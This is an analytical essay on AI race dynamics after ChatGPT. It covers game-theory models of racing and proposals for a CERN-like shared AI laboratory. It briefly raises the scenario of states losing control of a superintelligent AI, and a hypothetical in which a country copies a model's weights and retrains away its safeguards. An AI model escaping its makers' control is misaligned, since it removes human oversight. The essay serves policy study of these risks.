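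Bard opened to the public in March. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, calling the competition "a race to the bottom". In April Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis, who had asked for patience in November and was now in charge of catching up. He said the aim was to combine their computing power and engineers "to build the biggest possible things we can". The merger produced Gemini, Google's main family of models.

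### Technologies that people chose not to build

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She was writing mainly for people who feared that AI might kill everyone but dismissed slowing it down as impossible or extreme. She argued that societies hold back technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines for decades.

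Some of these technologies could have given a country an advantage over its rivals, but countries still did not pursue them, in some cases without any treaty. Grace also doubts that AI is a race worth winning, since building a system first brings no benefit if it kills everybody.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, had made a related argument in "Paths Untaken" in August 2022. He argued that people tend to think of technology as more inevitable than it is, because they can see the technologies that were built but easily forget those that were abandoned or never tried.

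Grace and Maas are right that people do not build everything they could, but their examples give less reason to think that chatbots could have stayed in the laboratory. Regulators had legal power over vaccines and nuclear reactors, many people find human cloning repugnant, and geoengineering had few customers. No regulator licensed language models in 2022, and OpenAI needed only two weeks to release one to the public. The vaccine is also a poor example for anyone arguing for more restraint, because the delay may have led to many deaths.

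Neither essay claims that the informal restraint of 2022 was stable. Grace is more interested in what people could still do, such as changing researchers' minds about whether to take part. Such persuasion worked on Leahy in 2019, when he had no product to sell.

### Would another company have released a chatbot anyway?

According to the Reuters report, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. If Altman had ignored the rumours in November and waited until March, OpenAI's chatbot would have come out about four months later. Other companies had their own chatbots by then.

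| Developer | Chatbot | Position in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA | In use inside the company, after managers decided against a release in May |
| Anthropic | Claude | Trained but held back |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 | Public since August, with little success |
| Character | Role-playing chatbots | Public |

Meta was open about its work. The full title of its paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) calls the system a "deployed conversational agent". The Chinese company Baidu planned to introduce a chatbot in March 2023, but news of this came after ChatGPT's release, so the plan may have been a reaction to it.

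These developers could also read about one another's methods. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017 and published Meena's design and the amount of its training data in 2020. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". ChatGPT came from scaling up ideas that OpenAI's rivals already had.

A company that withheld a model but published the method could only delay its competitors. To keep chatbots in the laboratory for a decade, the companies would probably have had to stop publishing their methods too, giving up the openness that made the field resemble CERN.

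The idea that ChatGPT was an accident has some merit. BlenderBot and Character's chatbots were already public and had not caused a code red, so releasing a chatbot was not enough to cause one. Meta withdrew another model, Galactica, after three days. Google employees still worried about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had shut down in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler. If ChatGPT had failed as badly, companies might have become more cautious. But GPT-4 was almost finished, and a chatbot based on it would have been considerably better than ChatGPT and hard for the public to ignore. Not releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 would most likely have delayed the boom by months, perhaps a year, rather than the decade or two that Hassabis had in mind.

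If both the Reuters report and Amodei's account are right, OpenAI hurried to beat a chatbot that Anthropic had decided not to release. OpenAI knew only that the chatbot existed, so Anthropic's restraint could not reassure it. A public promise to hold Claude back might have calmed Altman for a while, but it would have made no difference to Meta, which was already putting its models online, or to the founders of Character, who had left Google because it would not release their model.

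## The view that competition ruled out a slow path

In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot, but OpenAI released one. People who think competition ruled out a slow path see this as the normal result of a race in which coming first is worth a great deal and no developer can check whether the others are holding back. In their view, replacing the head of one company with someone more careful would mostly change which company came first. OpenAI was founded partly because its founders did not trust Google to build AGI alone.

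The argument predates today's chatbots. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned it into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and researchers are still extending that model.

### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner runs its system, so the losers' safety levels make no difference.

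A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the more careful it is, the easier it is for the follower to overtake by being less careful. Call the leader's advantage in capability L. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − L, where s is the leader's safety. Winning is then worth about s − L to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

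s − L ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ L ÷ e.

So the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result with only a short verbal argument.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would be worth 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win is worth the same (half of 0.4). If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety of just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. With this lead, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken only if enmity is 0.2 or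 less.

In the same example, the teams might want an agreement but have trouble keeping it. If both teams with an enmity of 0.5 promised complete safety, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then secretly lower its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which is worth almost 0.8 to it. With an enmity of 1, the follower would have no reason to sign, because a safe victory for its rival is worth nothing to it.

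### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and recklessness less. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
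|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know one another's capabilities, the danger grows because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

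More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to this state, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would work. By 2022 the leading companies knew that scaling up existing methods produced large gains. If the model is right, that discovery alone would have made the companies less careful, even with the same people in charge.

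The percentages aren't forecasts, because a lead of 0.2 has no real-world unit and the risks are high partly because giving up all precautions is worth as much as half the range of capability. The model also assumes that safety always slows development and that the race ends when somebody wins. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, question both assumptions. Customers may pay more for a safe product, and courts and regulators can punish companies for an unsafe one, which is why drug companies don't usually compete by cutting safety. The race may also have no end. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, so being first may bring little advantage.

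### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness to measure how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state that leads its only rival by 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98 per cent when it is 20. With no luck, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, as in the 2013 model.

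Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a state then gains more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also changes the earlier result about information. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and abandon caution. In one example with high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

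This may help to explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could hold back models between 2019 and 2022 but not afterwards. At first, nobody knew whether a chatbot could attract a large audience, so the reward for rushing one out was uncertain. ChatGPT showed that a chatbot could do so, and that a few months could matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar change in nuclear physics around 1940, when scientists in the United States began to conceal their results.

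Misjudging a rival can be enough to start a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. The comparison with AI is loose, since building more missiles is different from building them carelessly. But OpenAI also hurried in November 2022 because of rumours about a competitor.

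A bigger lead doesn't always reduce the risk either. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising that research, add that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A laggard that finds losing unacceptable, and expects to lose otherwise, has a reason to use the risky technology.

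### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

The view that a slow path was impossible is strongest if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this model of the race to supporters of racing and disputes it. The alternative is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other won't.

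Askell and colleagues give a rule that covers both games. A company gets A if both companies are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone cuts corners, and D if both do. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, it should be careful too when

p × A + (1 − p) × B > p × C + (1 − p) × D.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whether its rival is careful (C > A) or races (D > B), so no amount of trust is enough. In a trust game, a company does better by being careful if its rival is careful too (A > C), so it should be careful once the probability p that its rival will be careful is above (D − B) ÷ (A − C + D − B). Companies can therefore make cooperation easier by earning trust or by changing the payoffs. OpenAI tried to change the payoffs in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close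 to AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise applied only when a project was close to AGI, so it gave no company a reason to delay releasing a chatbot.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the US and China would be in a trust game if they raced to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but say it makes racing self-defeating. A state that expected to lose would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres before its rival finished. If the makers lost control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would also threaten the state that built it, and neither state would win. If they kept control, the few people in charge might become too powerful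 for any democracy to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races. This must be a mistake, because holding back would then always be the better choice. If those two numbers are swapped, the rule above implies that each state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance (about 11 per cent) that the other will. This is why they think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

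I would not put much weight on the 11 per cent.

 

The threshold depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. If that outcome is worth −31 instead of 0, the state needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman get a low threshold because they think a race would be about as bad as losing one, but a government might disagree. They also describe a case in which a rational state would build the system. In it, the US sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If American leaders fear Chinese dominance as much as extinction, they will build it.

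Leaders of AI companies often talk as if they were in a trust game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies that care only about profit. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from continuing, each company continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each would stop if and only if its rival stopped. The same two companies can therefore move into a trust game as their technology becomes more dangerous.

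The risk may have to be quite high before companies prefer to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI improves without stopping it. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the companies are in danger only when their AI gets ahead of it. Suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI does in a race. Their formulas imply that two evenly matched companies earn more by pacing only if the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5 per cent a year. Even then, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by slowing down alone. A company that also cared about harm to other people would slow down at a lower level of risk.

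*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the players race however large the possible catastrophe is. This can happen if each expects the other to go ahead anyway, because a company that waited would face much the same disaster and give up its chance of winning. A bigger disaster would therefore not make waiting more attractive.

### Talking a race into existence

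Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. A government that keeps hearing that its rival will never hold back will think restraint by the rival less likely (a lower p in the trust game), and so has little reason to hold back itself.

American companies have often talked this way when they wanted something from the government. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California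 bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, that the race is really between American companies. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and most of their influential advisers doubted that it was close. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a national AGI project would need. The two articles are not independent, since Transformer's writer was working with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a paper about the same subject.

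However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, also mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, though cautiously.

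The criticism of race rhetoric doesn't show that the companies could have slowed down by themselves in 2022. Google declared its code red because of OpenAI and the threat to its search business, and it would have had the same reason to hurry if nobody had mentioned China. But if the race was mostly American, one government could have imposed the same rules on every serious competitor. The usual objection is that China would have overtaken the US. A good reply, from an article in Lawfare, is that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often speeds up rivals who copy the leader. A slower American industry would have given Chinese companies less to copy, although it would also have given them more time to catch up.

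### What would decide between them

Whether competitors are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on the size of the lead, which researchers can measure at least roughly. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when two states are almost level. In November 2022 OpenAI was ahead by months at most, so no company could spend a year on extra precautions and still be sure of coming first.

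The number of rivals also matters. OpenAI and DeepMind might have been able to reach an understanding when they were the only two companies that took AGI seriously. By late 2022, it would also have had to include Anthropic, Meta, Character and perhaps Baidu. The cost of frontier models limits the number of rivals, but falling prices for older capabilities tend to increase it.

It is harder to measure how far competitors agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues point to the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a later poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven researchers belong to the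 Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and commissioned the poll, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll found similar support. Polls also measure public opinion, while the models depend on what competitors believe and what they think their rivals believe, since one competitor that sees little danger can be enough to keep the others racing.

Shared fear still doesn't help much if companies can't check what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a company learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster, even though each would have stopped if it could watch the other. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly confirm a rival's stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, since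 a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about checking for a national superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see. They admit that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make this harder. Checking the kind of restraint that companies practised in 2022 would have been harder still, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether a company has finished a chatbot and decided not to release it.

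## The view that a single shared laboratory would be needed

Putting all frontier work in one laboratory would make cheating easier to spot. An inspector could look for large training runs anywhere else, instead of having to find out how careful each of several companies is and what it has finished but not released. Proponents think the extra decade or two that Hassabis wanted was possible only with a single laboratory.

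Most proposals for a shared laboratory would not create those terms. They would help somebody catch up with the leading companies, or give more people access to what such companies build. The designs differ in who belongs, who pays and how fast the laboratory is meant to develop AI. But the laboratory's effect on developers outside it depends almost entirely on whether it can stop them from training their own models.

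### A laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the most detailed design for an exclusive laboratory. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training. Member governments would outlaw larger training runs everywhere else. Almost all AI companies rent computing from cloud providers, which already record the size of each customer's job, so governments could order the providers to refuse any above the limit. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on smaller systems, such as those that read medical scans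 or detect fraud, would continue as before.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, and its scientists would try to build something equally capable that they could prove safe. They would move slowly to more capable models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop building until new evidence or a breakthrough appeared. This is very close to Hassabis's wish to understand each step before taking the next. The benefits would also arrive in the order he describes, first from specialised scientific systems like AlphaFold, which might lead to a cure for cancer, and only later from general-purpose systems.

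The design has large gaps. Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget, and they say they do not address whether governments would agree to the ban. They imagine that the US and a small group of other countries would ban large training runs at home and later turn those bans into a treaty. In 2023, when they saw the field as a handful of American companies, this might have covered nearly all the important developers. It would cover fewer of them now that Chinese companies also compete. The Future of Life Institute's plan for a single training facility also depends on having power over developers outside it.

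Hausenloy and colleagues, citing the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. A network makes one group's mistake less likely to go unnoticed, but it means more buildings to guard and more people with access to dangerous models. It would slow AI down only if its members held the monopoly jointly, and even then they might race one another, as CERN's teams did to find the W and Z particles.

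*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers a version for allies, which combines a US-led public-private partnership to build frontier AI with a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China stayed outside the partnership, the treaty alone would have to slow the race, and the partnership would be the American competitor in it.

### Laboratories that would leave the companies alone

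Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017 because he thought AI was stuck. In his view, university groups were too small and companies were too interested in short-term products, so he wanted an international public effort to restart progress.

Six years later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described two possible laboratories. Its co-authors included Bengio and several employees of Google DeepMind or OpenAI. One laboratory, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership between governments and companies to buy or build advanced AI for people whom the market serves badly. Member states and development programmes would fund it. The paper compares it to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies.

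The Collaborative's only influence over the pace of AI would be its power to choose its members. It could offer its technology to countries that accepted certain rules, such as limits on military AI. This might persuade a country with no AI industry, but the US and China already have the technology and would lose little by refusing.

The other laboratory, the AI Safety Project, would resemble CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. It would have plenty of computing power, and leading developers would agree to let its researchers study their models. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups to start it, and others to join later.

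Companies would have good reasons to hesitate. A researcher with access to a model might copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, or collect its answers to imitate it. Safety experts who moved to the Project would also leave the companies that build the models, which could make those companies less careful. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments and point out that outsiders can run many tests without holding the weights. Research on a model's inner workings needs the weights, but an older model is often enough. If all this worked, safety research would go faster and a careful developer would lose less time by being careful, but the Project still couldn't make an impatient developer wait.

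### Europe's attempts to catch up

European governments have taken the CERN comparison further than anyone else. Von der Leyen gave it official backing in a July 2024 proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a Euractiv headline about her nod to a €100 billion "CERN for AI". Several groups already had competing proposals. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, lists CLAIRE's "moonshot", a fund for Europe's digital public infrastructure and a plan from the European Commission's own science advisers.

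Science|Business reported in April 2024 that the advisers were worried that technology giants dominated AI research. They asked for a modest project, a well-equipped, publicly funded centre that European academics could use, to be called the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). It would help scientists develop AI tools to speed up their own research, so a biologist might get the next AlphaFold sooner, but it would not slow down OpenAI or Google.

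The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argued in its first report that the EU could not gamble on foreign companies to make AI safe or "bank on regulation alone". It estimated that a serious laboratory would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. CFG has compared this to a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. The estimate comes to at least €10 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN receives from its members each year.

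Under CFG's 2025 blueprint, the laboratory's founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and have less access. Unusually, CFG wants politicians instead of scientists on the governing board. It expects governments to try to influence the laboratory in any case and would prefer them to do so openly. Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians, and managers would make the daily decisions.

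The research would follow the example of ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan, then have five to seven years and a lot of freedom to carry it out. Sensitive work would stay in secure premises, while other programmes would be spread across partner institutions, which would also let more countries share in the spending. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of spending on computing and staff for foundational research, because it fears that managers would otherwise come to favour work with quick results.

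That rule would protect slow science within the laboratory, but CFG wants the laboratory as a whole to "move at the speed of AI progress" and one day to extend the abilities of the world's most advanced systems. European readers may have good reasons to want this, but it is nearly the opposite of what Hassabis described to Abram.

Europe has so far built mostly computing centres. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* explains that the EU's "AI Factories" are hubs where people can develop generative models on public supercomputers. CFG calculated in early 2025 that €400 million, the most the EU would spend on computing for one factory, would buy about 5,000 leading chips. Companies such as OpenAI were then building clusters of more than 100,000.

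The planned "gigafactories" are larger. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven, hoping for €30 billion in total, of which up to €10 billion could be public money. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would be American.

The Commission is also developing RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. In a submission about the programme, CFG warned that scattered resources drive European researchers to Silicon Valley, London and Beijing, and argued that frontier research needs chips and talent in one place. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who had accused the Commission of playing with words, also argued in February 2026 for a single centre with long-term public commitment, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

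On 2 December 2026, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, announced a project nearer to a real laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission. It will be a non-profit laboratory committed to open science, with initial funding of a little over €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD, have promised €800 million of this over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027 and that the aim is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

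EFAI is meant for the kind of projects that advocates of slow research want, those "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and too demanding for universities. Its founders also hope for breakthroughs beyond today's language models, so it might explore ideas that companies neglect. But it is small. The participating countries plan to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. That is roughly a ninth of the chips in the clusters that CFG described almost two years earlier.

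### Frontier AI for scientists

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Days later, in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) called for publicly funded frontier AI for researchers. All researchers would get free basic access, and those with bigger projects would apply for more computing. He sees an opportunity for Canada and the EU to do this together, since both already fund public computing. Canada alone has committed 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years.

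Koukoulopoulos wants a public system because scientists type unpublished ideas into companies' models and need to know that nobody will reuse them, and because companies keep their strongest models for their own staff and a few collaborators. He also thinks companies' haste can hurt science. Julia Stadlmann spent two years improving a record on gaps between prime numbers that had stood for over a decade, and AI-assisted rivals beat her result within days.

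His remedy would do more to make research fair than to slow it down. He accepts that public AI can't stop companies from pursuing scientific results. If every mathematician had had the same tools, someone would probably have beaten Stadlmann's record just as quickly, though it might have been another academic.

| Design | Members | Money | Power over outsiders | Intended pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
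| MAGIC | The US, China and any willing state | Member states, no figure | Members ban large training runs elsewhere | Slow, with proof of safety before each step |
| Bengio's network | Fewer than ten coordinated laboratories | No figure | None, unless it shares a monopoly | Depends on the monopoly |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | States and development programmes, no figure | Can refuse to share its technology | Wider access |
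| AI Safety Project | At first the US, Britain, companies and civil society | No figure | None | Faster safety research |
| EDIRAS | The EU | The Commission | None | Faster science |
| CFG's laboratory | European countries and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | None | Fast, with safety thresholds |
| Koukoulopoulos's public AI | The EU and Canada | Public funds | None | Faster science for more people |
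| EFAI | Seven countries and the Commission | Over €1 billion | None | Long-term research alongside the race |

### What a slow laboratory would need

Even a shared laboratory with a monopoly might rush if its members pressed it to. To spend ten years on foundational research, it would need long-term funding, its own computing resources, reviews it had to pass before moving to each new stage, security, a way to monitor outsiders, and benefits that made members want to stay.

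If the laboratory's funding did not depend on sales, its managers could hold back a finished model while they studied it. CFG's design gives them less freedom because it counts on some income from licensing models and renting out spare computing power. Governments may also lose patience. CFG says AI chips last about four years on average, so a twenty-year programme would need about five sets, and finance ministers could question the laboratory's slow progress at each purchase.

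The laboratory would also need as much computing power as the leading AI developers, since a discovery about small models may not hold for large ones. If it rented this from the big cloud companies, it would depend on firms whose AI work it was meant to replace. Even if it owned its machines, a European laboratory that used American chips could expand only as long as the US government allowed it to buy more.

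A stage gate requires a project to show certain results before it gets the resources for its next stage. Suppose the laboratory wanted to train a model with ten times as much computing power as the last one. A committee with no stake in the project would check the existing model against tests agreed in advance, and unless the model passed, the laboratory would not get the extra computing power. MAGIC's rule is a stage gate. CFG also plans thresholds, but crossing one would mainly tighten security, monitoring and oversight, so the work could continue.

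Nobody knows how to prove a large general-purpose model safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind. A strict requirement for proof might therefore go unmet for decades, until impatient governments replaced it with something easier. A limit on computing power alone would also miss a model that became more dangerous through a better algorithm.

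MAGIC's security rules would make it an unusual place to do science. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building, and scientists would know only their own part of the work. They would accept checks on their private lives, the threat of prison for leaks and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues find the Manhattan Project encouraging because the US Army kept it secret even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the project is at least as good an example of such security failing, since Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the bomb.

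Checking on outsiders gets harder the longer the laboratory takes. Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. The estimate rests partly on image-recognition systems, and the trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for a decade. But even if costs fell half as fast, the model would cost about $300,000 in ten years, which many companies and universities could afford. MAGIC would lower the limit on computing over time, but its inspectors would then have to watch thousands of organisations instead of the thirty or so that, by one 2023 estimate, could gather enough chips for a leading model.

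Members would also need a reason to accept all this. MAGIC would offer them its scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country, and later part of the profits from general-purpose systems. This offer is very good for a country with no frontier company, but the US would give up a lead worth a great deal of money and power for an equal share of something that might be delayed by twenty years. Some members might also ask for the models themselves, which the laboratory could not hand over without weakening its security.

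### A member leaves with the weights

Suppose a laboratory like MAGIC has existed for six years. It has trained a powerful model and is holding it back while a committee reviews it. One member country decides that the others are too cautious. It gives notice that it will withdraw and calls its scientists home, and one of them has copied the model's weights.

The country can use the model almost at once, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. It can also remove any safeguards with a little retraining. The laboratory's decision not to release the model then gives little protection. Building a better model is harder because it requires large data centres. The remaining members can stop selling chips to a small country that has few of them, but the US and China already have data centres and can continue the laboratory's work.

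CFG's blueprint would let members punish a country for passing technology on without permission by suspending its votes, restricting its access to technology and finally expelling it. These penalties may restrain a country that wants to stay, but they do nothing to one that has already left with the technology it wanted. MAGIC's ban on chip exports would hurt more, but slowly, because the chips the country already owns would keep working for years.

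The rest of the laboratory would then be in a race. Armstrong and colleagues calculate safety as lead divided by enmity, so if enmity was 0.5, a laboratory that was 0.6 ahead of every outsider could be completely safe. If the departing country's copy cut that lead to 0.1, the laboratory's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. The exact numbers matter little, but the laboratory could be careful only because it had a long lead, and one stolen file could remove most of that lead.

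The laboratory could make this kind of departure less attractive. It could let members use its models remotely without giving them the files, or keep parts of the weights at separate sites so that no single employee could copy everything. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the building in a neutral country such as Singapore, where no powerful member could seize it. Members could also promise to cut off chip sales to any member that left with secrets, so that they would not have to negotiate a response in a crisis. Scientists would still remember what they had learned, and a government that had just recalled them would probably not enforce a contract forbidding them to work.

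Suspicion alone could break up the laboratory. If the US believed that China was about to leave with the weights, it would have a reason to take them first. The single laboratory therefore has the same weakness as a promise between rival companies, and the members that could do best alone have the most to gain by leaving.

### Power, secrecy and delay

Some people would worry even more about a laboratory that survived all this. It alone could build what might be the most powerful technology in the world, and whoever controlled the laboratory might be impossible to resist. Supporters reply that a few companies already have much of this power and that a treaty would at least give other countries a say. This reply is fair but incomplete, because companies compete for customers and staff, and critics of one can take their business to another. A network of laboratories, or a separate agency to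 approve releases, would restore some of these checks and make secrets harder to keep. CFG itself says the world needs "multiple centers of innovation", which is an argument against giving anyone a monopoly.

Secrecy might also harm the research. CERN must publish its results, while MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from its own member countries. This vetting is sensible because a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model, which might be easier to control, could also make the largest models much more powerful. The laboratory could publish the tests and safety methods that seemed harmless to share and withhold the rest. Even so, Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. An extra decade in a closed laboratory could therefore do less for safety than a decade of research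 done in many places.

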